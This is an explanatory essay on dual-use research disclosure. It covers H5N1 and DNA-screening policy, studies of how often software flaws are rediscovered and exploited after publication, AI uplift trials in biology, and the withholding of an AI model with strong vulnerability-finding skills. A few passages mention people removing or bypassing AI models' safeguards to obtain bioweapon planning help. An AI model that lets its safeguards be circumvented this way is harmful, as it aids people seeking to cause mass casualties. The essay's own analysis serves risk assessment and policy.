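*A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015), written by the two board members, noted that the debate had largely moved from misuse to laboratory safety. In 2014, US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the government stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments on flu and two other viruses, a pause that lasted until December 2017.

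### Rules on research and access to data

Nearly everyone involved in the H5N1 dispute agreed that the questions were raised too late. Relman called the timing "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". An expert panel had recommended this line of research in 2006 with close attention to laboratory safety, but one of its members recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface". Since 2012, US policy has therefore focused on reviewing experiments before and during the work, when officials can still prevent a dangerous result.

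A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready, and allowed agencies to bar violators from federal research money for up to five years. NIH asked its grant holders to identify affected projects and in July 2025 moved to suspend dozens of them. The September deadline passed without a new policy. The order mainly governs which experiments the government pays for, so it gives journals little guidance on whether to publish results that already exist.

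It also called for new rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA use software to check whether a customer has ordered part of a known pathogen or toxin. In *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues showed that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that this software often missed. They worked entirely on computers and never made the proteins. Before publishing, they helped the software's developers prepare an update, which caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

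Wittmann and colleagues published their paper but withheld some of the data and code behind it. Researchers who want the sensitive parts have to apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which checks who they are and why they want them. The conditions are stricter for more hazardous material. This is close to what the American board had wanted for the bird-flu papers. Participants at the 2012 meeting in Geneva had discussed who would control access, who would qualify and how the details would be kept confidential, but found no answers they could quickly put into practice. Restricting access was easier for Wittmann and colleagues because a single organisation could hold the files and there was no existing agreement with other countries about sharing them.

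But the old objection still applies, because the AI design tools were already free to download and a capable specialist could probably recreate much of what Wittmann and colleagues withheld. Restricted access mainly hinders people who could use the finished files but could not produce them. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommended wider use of tiered access, with records of who had seen what. It also called for institutions and journals to review risky papers before submission, and for publishers, funders and security agencies to agree on criteria for removing or delaying details.

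## How much do attacks rise when a software flaw is published?

The effects of publication are easier to measure in computer security than in biology, because attacks on software happen every day and leave traces.

People were claiming that attackers already knew about security flaws long before computers existed. During the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked locks that English makers had presented as unpickable, and some people complained that he was teaching burglars. An 1853 treatise on locks that drew on his work replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". It added that honest people needed to know which locks were weak, because thieves would be the first to use the knowledge. But Hobbs had taken 51 hours over 16 days to open the most famous lock, so his method can't have been common among burglars.

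### From discovery to attack

Typically, a researcher finds a security flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker writes a patch, which is a correction that users install, and releases it with a public notice. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE. Someone writes code that exploits the flaw, often to prove that the flaw is real or to let defenders test their own systems, and may publish that code. Attackers adapt it, or compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the patch corrected. They can keep attacking until everyone has installed the patch, which may take years.

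Attackers can also use a flaw before anyone has disclosed it publicly, which is called a zero-day attack. Bilge and Dumitras (2013) point out in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* that it is usually impossible to tell whether the software's maker or the criminals discovered a flaw first.

Someone who finds a flaw has three broad choices. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details at once, even if no patch exists. This practice spread in the 1990s, when researchers were tired of companies ignoring their private reports. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes when a patch is ready or a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days. The third choice is to disclose nothing and either sell the flaw or keep it for spying, as intelligence agencies do.

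Supporters of full disclosure often say that attackers already know about the flaw, whereas an agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that they don't. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if flaws are rediscovered rarely enough and last long enough, officials would rarely vote to disclose them, even when acting in good faith.

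### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rediscovery happens when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. Measuring it is a direct test of whether attackers already know about a flaw. Two studies measured it in 2017 and got different results.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied records of 207 exploits that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016. They thought the collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold. Over the whole 14 years, people outside the group made about 40% of the underlying flaws public. In a typical year the figure was 5.76%, and in a typical 90 days it was 0.87%.

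They also estimated how long a flaw stays secret, using 127 exploits with good enough records. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months of BUSBY's discovery, and half within five years. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined software makers' records of 2,679 reported flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. At least two different parties had reported 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14.0% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, but that figure is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the records are poor. For example, two parties found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, yet the project's records list only one.

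The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper counted some duplicate Chrome reports that came from the same person or from Google's own automatic testing. The revision lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. In the first version, Herr and colleagues also combined their rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency (NSA) was holding, and suggested that rediscovery of those flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They removed this calculation from the revision and wrote that they could not make strong claims about the agency's stock.

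The two studies counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw only if it became public, so a foreign spy agency's secret discovery would not count. Herr and colleagues required only a second report to the software's maker, and the maker itself could be one of the two parties. The studies also covered different flaws. BUSBY's staff looked for flaws they could turn into working exploits, and probably used different methods from people who report bugs for rewards. Those bug reporters often use the same automatic tools and read about one another's discoveries, so they are more likely to find the same flaws.

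The studies also tracked flaws for different lengths of time. Ablon and Bogart could follow a flaw for years, but Herr and colleagues could detect a second discovery only before the maker issued a patch, because few people report a flaw once a patch is out. Herr and colleagues still described their rates as the chance of rediscovery within a year.

If the chance of rediscovery is p each year, the chance over n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a flaw has an average life of L years and the same risk throughout, the chance is 1 − e^(−n/L). For a flaw that someone keeps secret, this gives:

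| Basis | Rediscovered within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, typical yearly loss of 5.76% | 6% | 16% |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | 13% | 35% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 11% | 29% |
| Herr and colleagues, all four programs | 13% | 33% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 22% | 52% |

The first two rows come from the same collection of exploits. The lower figure is a median across years, and some years were much worse. The stockpile it covers also includes flaws that programmers had removed by accident while rewriting their code, without anyone else having to find them. The calculation of average life leaves those flaws out. The second row is probably the better guide for a newly found flaw, though it may still be too low for the first year, since a quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months. So the studies disagree less than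 their headline figures of 5.8% and 12.7% suggest.

The three-year figures for Herr and colleagues are the least certain. A secret flaw never gets a patch, so people could keep rediscovering it long after the researchers' records would have stopped. But more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, and only 10 of Chrome's 195 came after six months. A flaw that nobody else finds quickly may be hard to find, in which case the yearly chance of rediscovery would fall over time.

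At any of these rates, most flaws have no second known finder after a year. This is evidence against the locksmiths' claim as a general rule, although neither study could detect a criminal who found a flaw and told nobody. The claim may also hold better for less severe flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one grade lower.

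### Attacks before and after publication

Even when some attackers already know about a flaw, publication can reveal it to many more. In a 2012 study, Bilge and Dumitras used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They listed malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched past download records to see when each file first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

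They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest for two and a half years. Anyone who said that attackers already knew about these flaws would have been right.

But 15 of the 18 had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of malicious files exploiting the flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day, and the volume of attacks grew up to 100,000-fold. A few groups had been using the flaws quietly against chosen targets, and many others began using them after disclosure.

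This compares each flaw with itself, so the rise cannot be explained by published flaws being worse than unpublished ones, but the comparison has other weaknesses. Criminals repackage the same exploit in many files to avoid detection, so the number of files overstates the number of new attackers, though Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging could explain so large a rise. Attacks may also have been growing before publication, and that growth may have led people to discover some of the flaws. The method also missed many of the 43 zero-days that Symantec's analysts identified over the same four years, including some that attackers used only against selected targets.

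In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tried to estimate how many attacks would have happened without publication. They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots, computers set up only to attract attackers, in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They then searched the recordings for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some of these flaws were still secret when the recordings began, so they could serve as a comparison group. The researchers concluded that disclosure added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks by 0.48 per computer per day.

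These two results depend on a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but this appears in the calculation as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the effect of disclosure falls to about 0.27 attacks a day and the benefit of a patch disappears. All of that 0.27 comes from a sharp drop in attacks on secret flaws between the first two periods. The other seven comparisons average slightly below zero.

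A separate analysis in the same paper, which accounts for lasting differences between flaws, estimates that disclosure adds only 0.11 attacks a day, and the uncertainty in the underlying estimates is about as large. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few frequently attacked ones could easily sway the averages. The study is best read as weak evidence of a small rise, and it dates from a time when attackers worked very differently.

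Arora and colleagues' figures on speed are more informative. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication for flaws without a patch, but only 16 days after for flaws with one. They inferred that attackers learn how a flaw works from its patch, though software makers may also have hurried to patch the flaws that were easiest to attack. If attackers do learn from patches, even the most careful coordinated disclosure releases dangerous information and puts people who are slow to install the patch at risk.

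### Does published exploit code cause attacks?

In 2018 the security company Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, reported that attackers were about seven times as likely to use a flaw if exploit code for it existed. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public forecasting tool, estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, and it gives a higher estimate if exploit code has been published.

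This helps a company decide which of a thousand patches to install first. It doesn't show that publishing the code causes attacks, because researchers and attackers both prefer serious flaws in popular software. In an invented example, 100 flaws are serious and 900 are minor. Attackers use 20% of the serious flaws and 1% of the minor ones, whether or not code has been published. Researchers publish code for 80% of the serious flaws and 10% of the minor ones.

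| | Flaws | Flaws that attackers use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code published | 80 serious + 90 minor = 170 | 16 + 0.9 = 16.9 | 9.9% |
| No code published | 20 serious + 810 minor = 830 | 4 + 8.1 = 12.1 | 1.5% |

In this example, attackers are almost seven times as likely to use a flaw with published code as one without, even though the code has no effect on them. Statisticians can adjust for a flaw's severity and the software's popularity, but not for everything that makes a flaw attractive to both attackers and the people who publish code.

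Better evidence comes from the code attackers actually run. In 2023 the security company Trustwave reported on honeypots that imitated common business equipment. The network equipment maker Fortinet had patched a critical flaw in February, and researchers published exploit code the following week. According to SC Media, attacks began six days later, and every attacker Trustwave observed was using a modified version of the public code. Some had changed only the address of the server that would control the victim's machine, leaving the original placeholder names. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* adds that attacks on another flaw began 17 days after exploit code for it appeared. Three botnets, networks of hijacked machines under one controller, made 95% of the attempts.

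People who leave the placeholder names in someone else's code probably could not have written it themselves, or would not have bothered. So the release very likely made a difference for these attackers, though the botnets' owners might have bought an exploit or copied a rival's a few weeks later.

But publication does not always attract attackers. In 2016 Larry Cashdollar, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, published details of three flaws in add-ons for Joomla, a system for building websites. Decipher reports that criminals seemed not to notice for almost a year. Averages don't show how much the effect varies. Publication adds few or no attacks for most flaws and a great many for a small number.

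### The Shadow Brokers leak

In April 2017 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the NSA. One exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, on 14 March. By then the flaw was public, and anyone with enough skill could have studied the patch to see what it corrected. If a release adds little risk whenever the flaw is already public, this leak should have added very little.

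Four weeks later, on 12 May, criminals released WannaCry, a program that used the leaked exploit to spread from computer to computer without anyone clicking anything. It locked people's files so that the criminals could demand payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. Most victims were running Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months. In June another program, NotPetya, used the same exploit alongside other methods and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

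Nobody had launched a comparable attack in the month between the patch and the leak. Skilled readers could already find the flaw by studying the patch. The leak added a reliable tool that had taken a well-funded agency considerable work to build. Criminals might eventually have built their own, but every week of delay would have given more owners time to install the patch.

The claim was still true of at least one attacker. Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group that others had linked to China had been using a version of the NSA's tools since March 2016, more than a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after coming under attack. Herr and colleagues noted that other attackers had already used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, a rediscovery rate of 20%. They advised scepticism about this figure, because nobody outside the agency knows how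 many other flaws it held or whether these five were typical.

This case also shows that a government keeping a flaw secret risks having it stolen, which the rediscovery rates leave out. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 13%, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within three years is about 34%. If there is also a 5% yearly chance of theft, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of losing the secret to either rediscovery or theft in that time is about 44%.

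### GitHub's removal of exploit code

The leaked NSA tools were stolen, but researchers openly publish many exploits on GitHub, a software-sharing website owned by Microsoft. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft issued emergency patches for its Exchange email servers, which hackers were already breaking into. On 10 March, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang published exploit code for the flaws on GitHub. GitHub removed it within hours, explaining that the code targeted a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were already using.

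Several well-known researchers objected that defenders learn from such code and use it to test their systems, and some suspected that Microsoft was protecting its own product. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped the spread of WannaCry, replied that GitHub had removed code aimed at other companies' products before. He added that more than 50,000 Exchange servers still lacked the patch.

The security company ESET reported that same day that at least ten hacking groups were already using the flaws. Attackers therefore already had them, and GitHub gave these attacks as its reason for removing the code. The code would mainly have helped new attackers who could not write an exploit themselves, and they had plenty of unpatched servers to target. But copies were already circulating elsewhere by the time GitHub acted, so removing the code probably achieved much less than not publishing it would have.

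In June 2021 GitHub revised its rules to explicitly allow exploit code published for research. GitHub can still restrict such code in rare cases of widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack that is using GitHub itself to deliver the code. The change narrowed GitHub's grounds for removing code like Jang's, which attackers could download from the site but were not delivering to victims through it.

### Is the time to patch running out?

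Coordinated disclosure works best if users can install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras found that attackers exploited 42% of the flaws in their sample within 30 days of disclosure; the sample was limited to flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that were eventually exploited. DeepStrike, a security company, cites an estimate by the Google subsidiary Mandiant that attackers took five days on average to exploit flaws disclosed in 2023. These figures measure different things, but both cover only flaws that attackers exploited.

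The security company GreyNoise cites a finding by another firm, VulnCheck, that attackers used 28.96% of the flaws on its 2025 list of known exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day the flaws were published. The share was 23.6% in 2024. Some of the attacks on publication day may have been responses to the publication, and better detection may explain part of the increase.

These results are consistent with the low rediscovery rates because the two are percentages of different groups of flaws. Researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws a year, while DeepStrike reports that Google counted only 90 zero-days in use in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Attackers were therefore very probably not using a randomly chosen published flaw before its publication. Of the flaws that attackers are known to have used at some point, they had about 29% by publication day. People who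 say that attackers already know tend to remember the flaws that attackers used, because those made the news.

AI could raise rediscovery rates because it lets many people search the same code in similar ways. Herr and colleagues noted that when a search tool is widely available, criminals are more likely to be using it too. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model, which is now long out of date, a section of Linux code containing a flaw he had already found. The model found it in 8 of 100 attempts. If attempts are independent, 30 attempts would have about a 92% chance of finding the flaw at least once. But Heelan had selected the code, and someone searching all of Linux would have had a much harder task.

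Google reported a case outside the laboratory that July. Its analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, and its AI agent Big Sleep then found the flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google concluded that only the attackers had known about it until then. These two cases show that AI can rediscover flaws, but not how often this happens. To measure that rate, researchers would have to repeat the 2017 studies on flaws that people and AI systems have found since models like Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

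Flaws have an average life of 6.9 years, so the chance that someone else finds and publishes a given one during a 90-day disclosure period is about 3.5%. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast (an invented figure), the chance would rise to about 30%. The claim that others already have the flaw would then be true much more often, but it would still be false about 70% of the time at the end of the 90 days. To keep the risk at 3.5%, software makers would have to patch within nine days. A government trying to keep the flaw secret for three years would have about a 99% chance of failing.

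## How much does an AI model add to what the internet already gives?

Researchers can measure how much an AI model adds to the internet with a small, safe experiment. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and the model. The difference between their results is the uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than similar people can without it. Researchers can't run this kind of experiment on real criminals, because they can't leak a hacking tool to a random half of them and keep it from the rest.

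The internet-only group, or control group, makes this a test of the already-public claim. If 30% of the people with the model succeed, the model may have added a great deal or nothing. A 28% success rate in the control group would suggest that the internet was nearly enough, while a 3% rate would suggest that most of the successes depended on the model. An uplift trial estimates one part of the earlier formula for added harm, the rise in the share of people who can act. It doesn't measure how many people want to do harm or how much damage they would do.

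### A study without a control group

In 2023 Gopal and colleagues held an event at which participants asked a downloadable AI model, and a version of it with the safeguards removed, how to obtain a pandemic virus. The altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information. Critics objected that nobody had tried the same task with only the internet. Without that comparison, the event couldn't show whether a search engine would have supplied the same information.

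*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out six steps that a complete study of misuse should cover:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk of open-weight models, given those defences.
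5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper judged six of the seven studies incomplete, including the one by Gopal and colleagues. It rated four steps as missing from that study: the existing risk, the evidence of marginal risk, the ease of defence, and the uncertainties and assumptions.

Using the framework, Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors found that the marginal risk varies with the type of misuse. It was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users can adapt an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and low for automated searches for software flaws. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024, long before models like GLM-5.3, and would need redoing today.

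### The first trials, and how people read them

Two trials with control groups appeared within about a week of each other in early 2024. In the first, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), about a dozen three-person teams played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Teams had up to seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours.

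Experts then scored how viable each plan was on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. RAND, which published the study, said it found that the models "did not measurably change the risk".

The second trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. OpenAI randomly gave some of each group access to GPT-4, its best model at the time, and had everyone answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither rise was statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires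 that chance alone would produce a result like it less than 5% of the time. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was not large enough to be conclusive.

Two forum posts announced these results under the titles *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* and *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* (LLMs are large language models). But a trial that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. The first post did point to Mouton and colleagues' warning that their results were sensitive to who was in each team.

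OpenAI had also used a stricter threshold for significance than usual, because it was testing many measures and some would probably have passed the usual threshold by chance. It acknowledged that the overall difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only measure tested. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, argued that the study was therefore worrying rather than reassuring. OpenAI's correction was a normal precaution, and Marcus was right that the result was poor evidence of safety.

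### How a small trial misses a doubling

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people can complete a difficult task with the internet alone and that a model doubles this to 10%. Researchers put 50 people in a control group with only the internet and 50 in a group that also has the model. On average, 2.5 people will succeed in the control group and 5 in the model group, but the numbers will vary by chance. In about 22% of trials, the model group will do no better than the control group.

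If two people in the control group succeed, at least eight in the model group must succeed for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small numbers. Even if the model doubles people's chances of success, only about 13% of such trials would find a significant difference. Researchers would need about 380 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

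Dangerous biology is probably a case of this kind, since few untrained people would succeed at it with or without help. A better way to read a small trial is to work out the largest effect consistent with its results.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work, held in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone over eight weeks on five tasks that modelled a procedure with both medical and harmful uses. A control group of 76 had the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models of the time with their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

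Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by more than two and a half, or anything in between.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore looked at partial progress as well. Model users got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and an analysis that pooled all five tasks suggested that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The pooled analysis deserves less weight than the main result because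 the researchers devised it after seeing how few people finished. Together, the results suggest that these models gave novices modest help and that a very large effect is unlikely.

The control group also did better than expected on one task, which experts had thought would be hard without personal teaching. Of the people with only the internet, 55.3% managed it, compared with 68.8% of those with a model. For that task, people with a search engine and several weeks to practise could already learn much of the supposedly unwritten skill.

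### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that needed only a computer. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. The models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The plausible range for the odds ratio starts at 2.63, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Novices with a model also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert results.

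On one of the eight sets, the models gave no advantage, with average scores of 0.58 for the control group and 0.53 for the model users. For this set, the researchers had given everyone the published paper that described the key method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore only had to read the right source, not find it. If so, part of the models' advantage on other sets came from compiling public information. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for these problems and some models refused to help.

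### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

The models helped a lot at the computer but little in the laboratory, and an obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill. The models' age doesn't explain the difference, because both trials used models from mid-2025. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show people what to do with their hands.

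But a shortage of skill should not by itself cancel out a large advantage in planning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of people with the internet and 80% of people with a model make a workable plan, and that one in ten of those with a plan can carry it out, whichever group they are in. Then 2% of the internet group and 8% of the model group will succeed. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 6, which a trial could easily miss, but the model users are still four times as likely to succeed.

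The models' mistakes are another explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the conversations and notebooks of Active Site's model users. They focused on one stage of one task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the laboratory work. Sixty people reached this stage, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

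However, many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had ended up with a combination that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate in the laboratory was 41%, about twice the 21% for all 56. The 29 may have been more careful people, so 41% is probably too high for the rest. The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This is a good reason to expect greater uplift if the trial is repeated, though how much greater is unknown.

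A novice may not notice a mistake that an expert would catch at once. On a written test, a participant who gets a question wrong loses some marks and moves on, but in a laboratory one wrong choice can make weeks of careful work useless.

Some biosecurity specialists think people put too much faith in practical skill as a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors, argues that relying on people's inexperience in the laboratory is a weak security strategy. The group has about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so their view is informed, but they may have forgotten what it's like to be a beginner.

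### What developers report

AI companies run their own uplift trials, but few publish them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with reporting such a trial. It evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 trial. Anthropic's trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days writing a plan.

Anthropic's trials in 2026 were also small, and several had no control group at all. The details are in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model:

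| Model and date | Task | With the model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Write a laboratory protocol | 12 biologists | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Write a plan for a catastrophic scenario | 10 biologists | None described |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Write a plan involving a new chemical | 7 chemists | 3 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Write a plan for a catastrophic scenario | 5 teams of three | None described |
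| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Design a way to protect a crop | 5 biologists, each with an AI specialist | None described |

In the protocol trial, Anthropic reported that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, the control group averaged 27% of the available marks, and the model working alone averaged 68%. But even the best protocol from the people using Mythos Preview contained two errors, either of which would have guaranteed failure, and Anthropic warned that a perfect protocol would still be hard to carry out.

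Results from such small groups can vary by chance. In the same trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.6 of these fatal errors, while people using its successor, Opus 4.6, made 6.6. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this, but the Opus 4.5 group also had an extra day to fit in their 16 hours of work, and with about ten people in each group, a few weak participants could account for the difference.

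In the chemistry trial, Anthropic reported "significant uplift" over the people without the model, but the card gives no scores for either group. The control group had only three people, so one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result.

Where there was no control group, Anthropic's graders and participants guessed how people would have done without the model. In the June exercise on protecting a crop, graders estimated that work teams finished in 16 hours would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In September, according to Anthropic, seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. People are not very good at this kind of guess. As the Active Site trial went on, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that theirs was helping. The two groups completed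 the core tasks at about the same rate.

One reason Anthropic doesn't measure uplift more precisely is that a better estimate might not change its decisions. It already treats these models as possibly able to give serious help with known weapons, and it applies the corresponding safeguards. It also says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. This approach is sensible for a closed model with working safeguards, but it leaves less evidence for anyone deciding whether to publish the weights of a similar model, since users could remove its safeguards.

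### Does the control group still have only the internet?

The internet that the control group uses now contains a great deal of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, points out that search engines have AI built in and that websites publish AI-written text. People in the control group can also go home and ask a chatbot. Drug trials rarely have this problem, because the control group usually can't buy the experimental drug.

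This contamination makes a model look less useful than it is. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it, but 40% of the control group secretly use it. The control group's success rate will then be 7%, and a model that doubles people's chances will appear to improve them by only 43%.

Researchers try to keep AI out of their control groups. Hong and colleagues blocked known AI tools on the laboratory's devices and network, and only four of the 76 people in the control group later admitted to using AI. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues had their control group switch to a search page without AI summaries, though they could not rule out that some people used a chatbot elsewhere. Anthropic has described a control group limited to "2023 level online resources".

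Measuring what AI as a whole has added to the internet requires a control group without AI. But fewer and fewer people search without AI, and a company that wants to know what its own new model adds may need a control group with the AI that people already use. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, took this approach in a pilot on a programming task, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), giving some participants Claude Fable 5 and others the older Opus 4.6. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved in eight. A comparison like this leaves out the help that the older model already gives, which might include some of the most dangerous help.

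### Volunteers are not attackers

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most trials will recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI. A real attacker might be less capable than these students, or might have money, colleagues and years to work. Active Site's volunteers could not study between sessions or ask anyone for advice, which would lower their chances compared with an attacker's. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

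Average results also show little about the few people who pose the greatest risk. In Mouton and colleagues' trial, a team that focused on bypassing the models' safeguards produced the highest-scoring plan, according to AI CERTs. That team could have been lucky, but a real attack might need only one such team.

Trials also take so long that their results are often out of date. Active Site's volunteers finished in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026. By the time Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis in November, people were using much better models. Tests of a model by itself are far quicker, but nobody yet knows how well they predict what a person can do in a laboratory. In October 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to researchers who will try to find out (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

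## Does matching a withheld model with cheap ones show it was safe to release?

Computer security allows a quicker test than an uplift trial, because a model can search real software for flaws by itself and the software's maintainers can check what it reports. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, other companies tested publicly available models on some of the flaws it had found within days. Two of them concluded that much of the withheld ability was already public.

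Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) restricted the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and did not plan a general release. It justified this head start for defenders by arguing that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In October it moved the project's members into a programme with three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals. The original restriction makes sense only if people outside the group could not do the same things with the models they already had.

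Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described how Anthropic's staff used Mythos to find security flaws in software. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a flaw. Mythos ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then searched different files, running the program to test possible flaws, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

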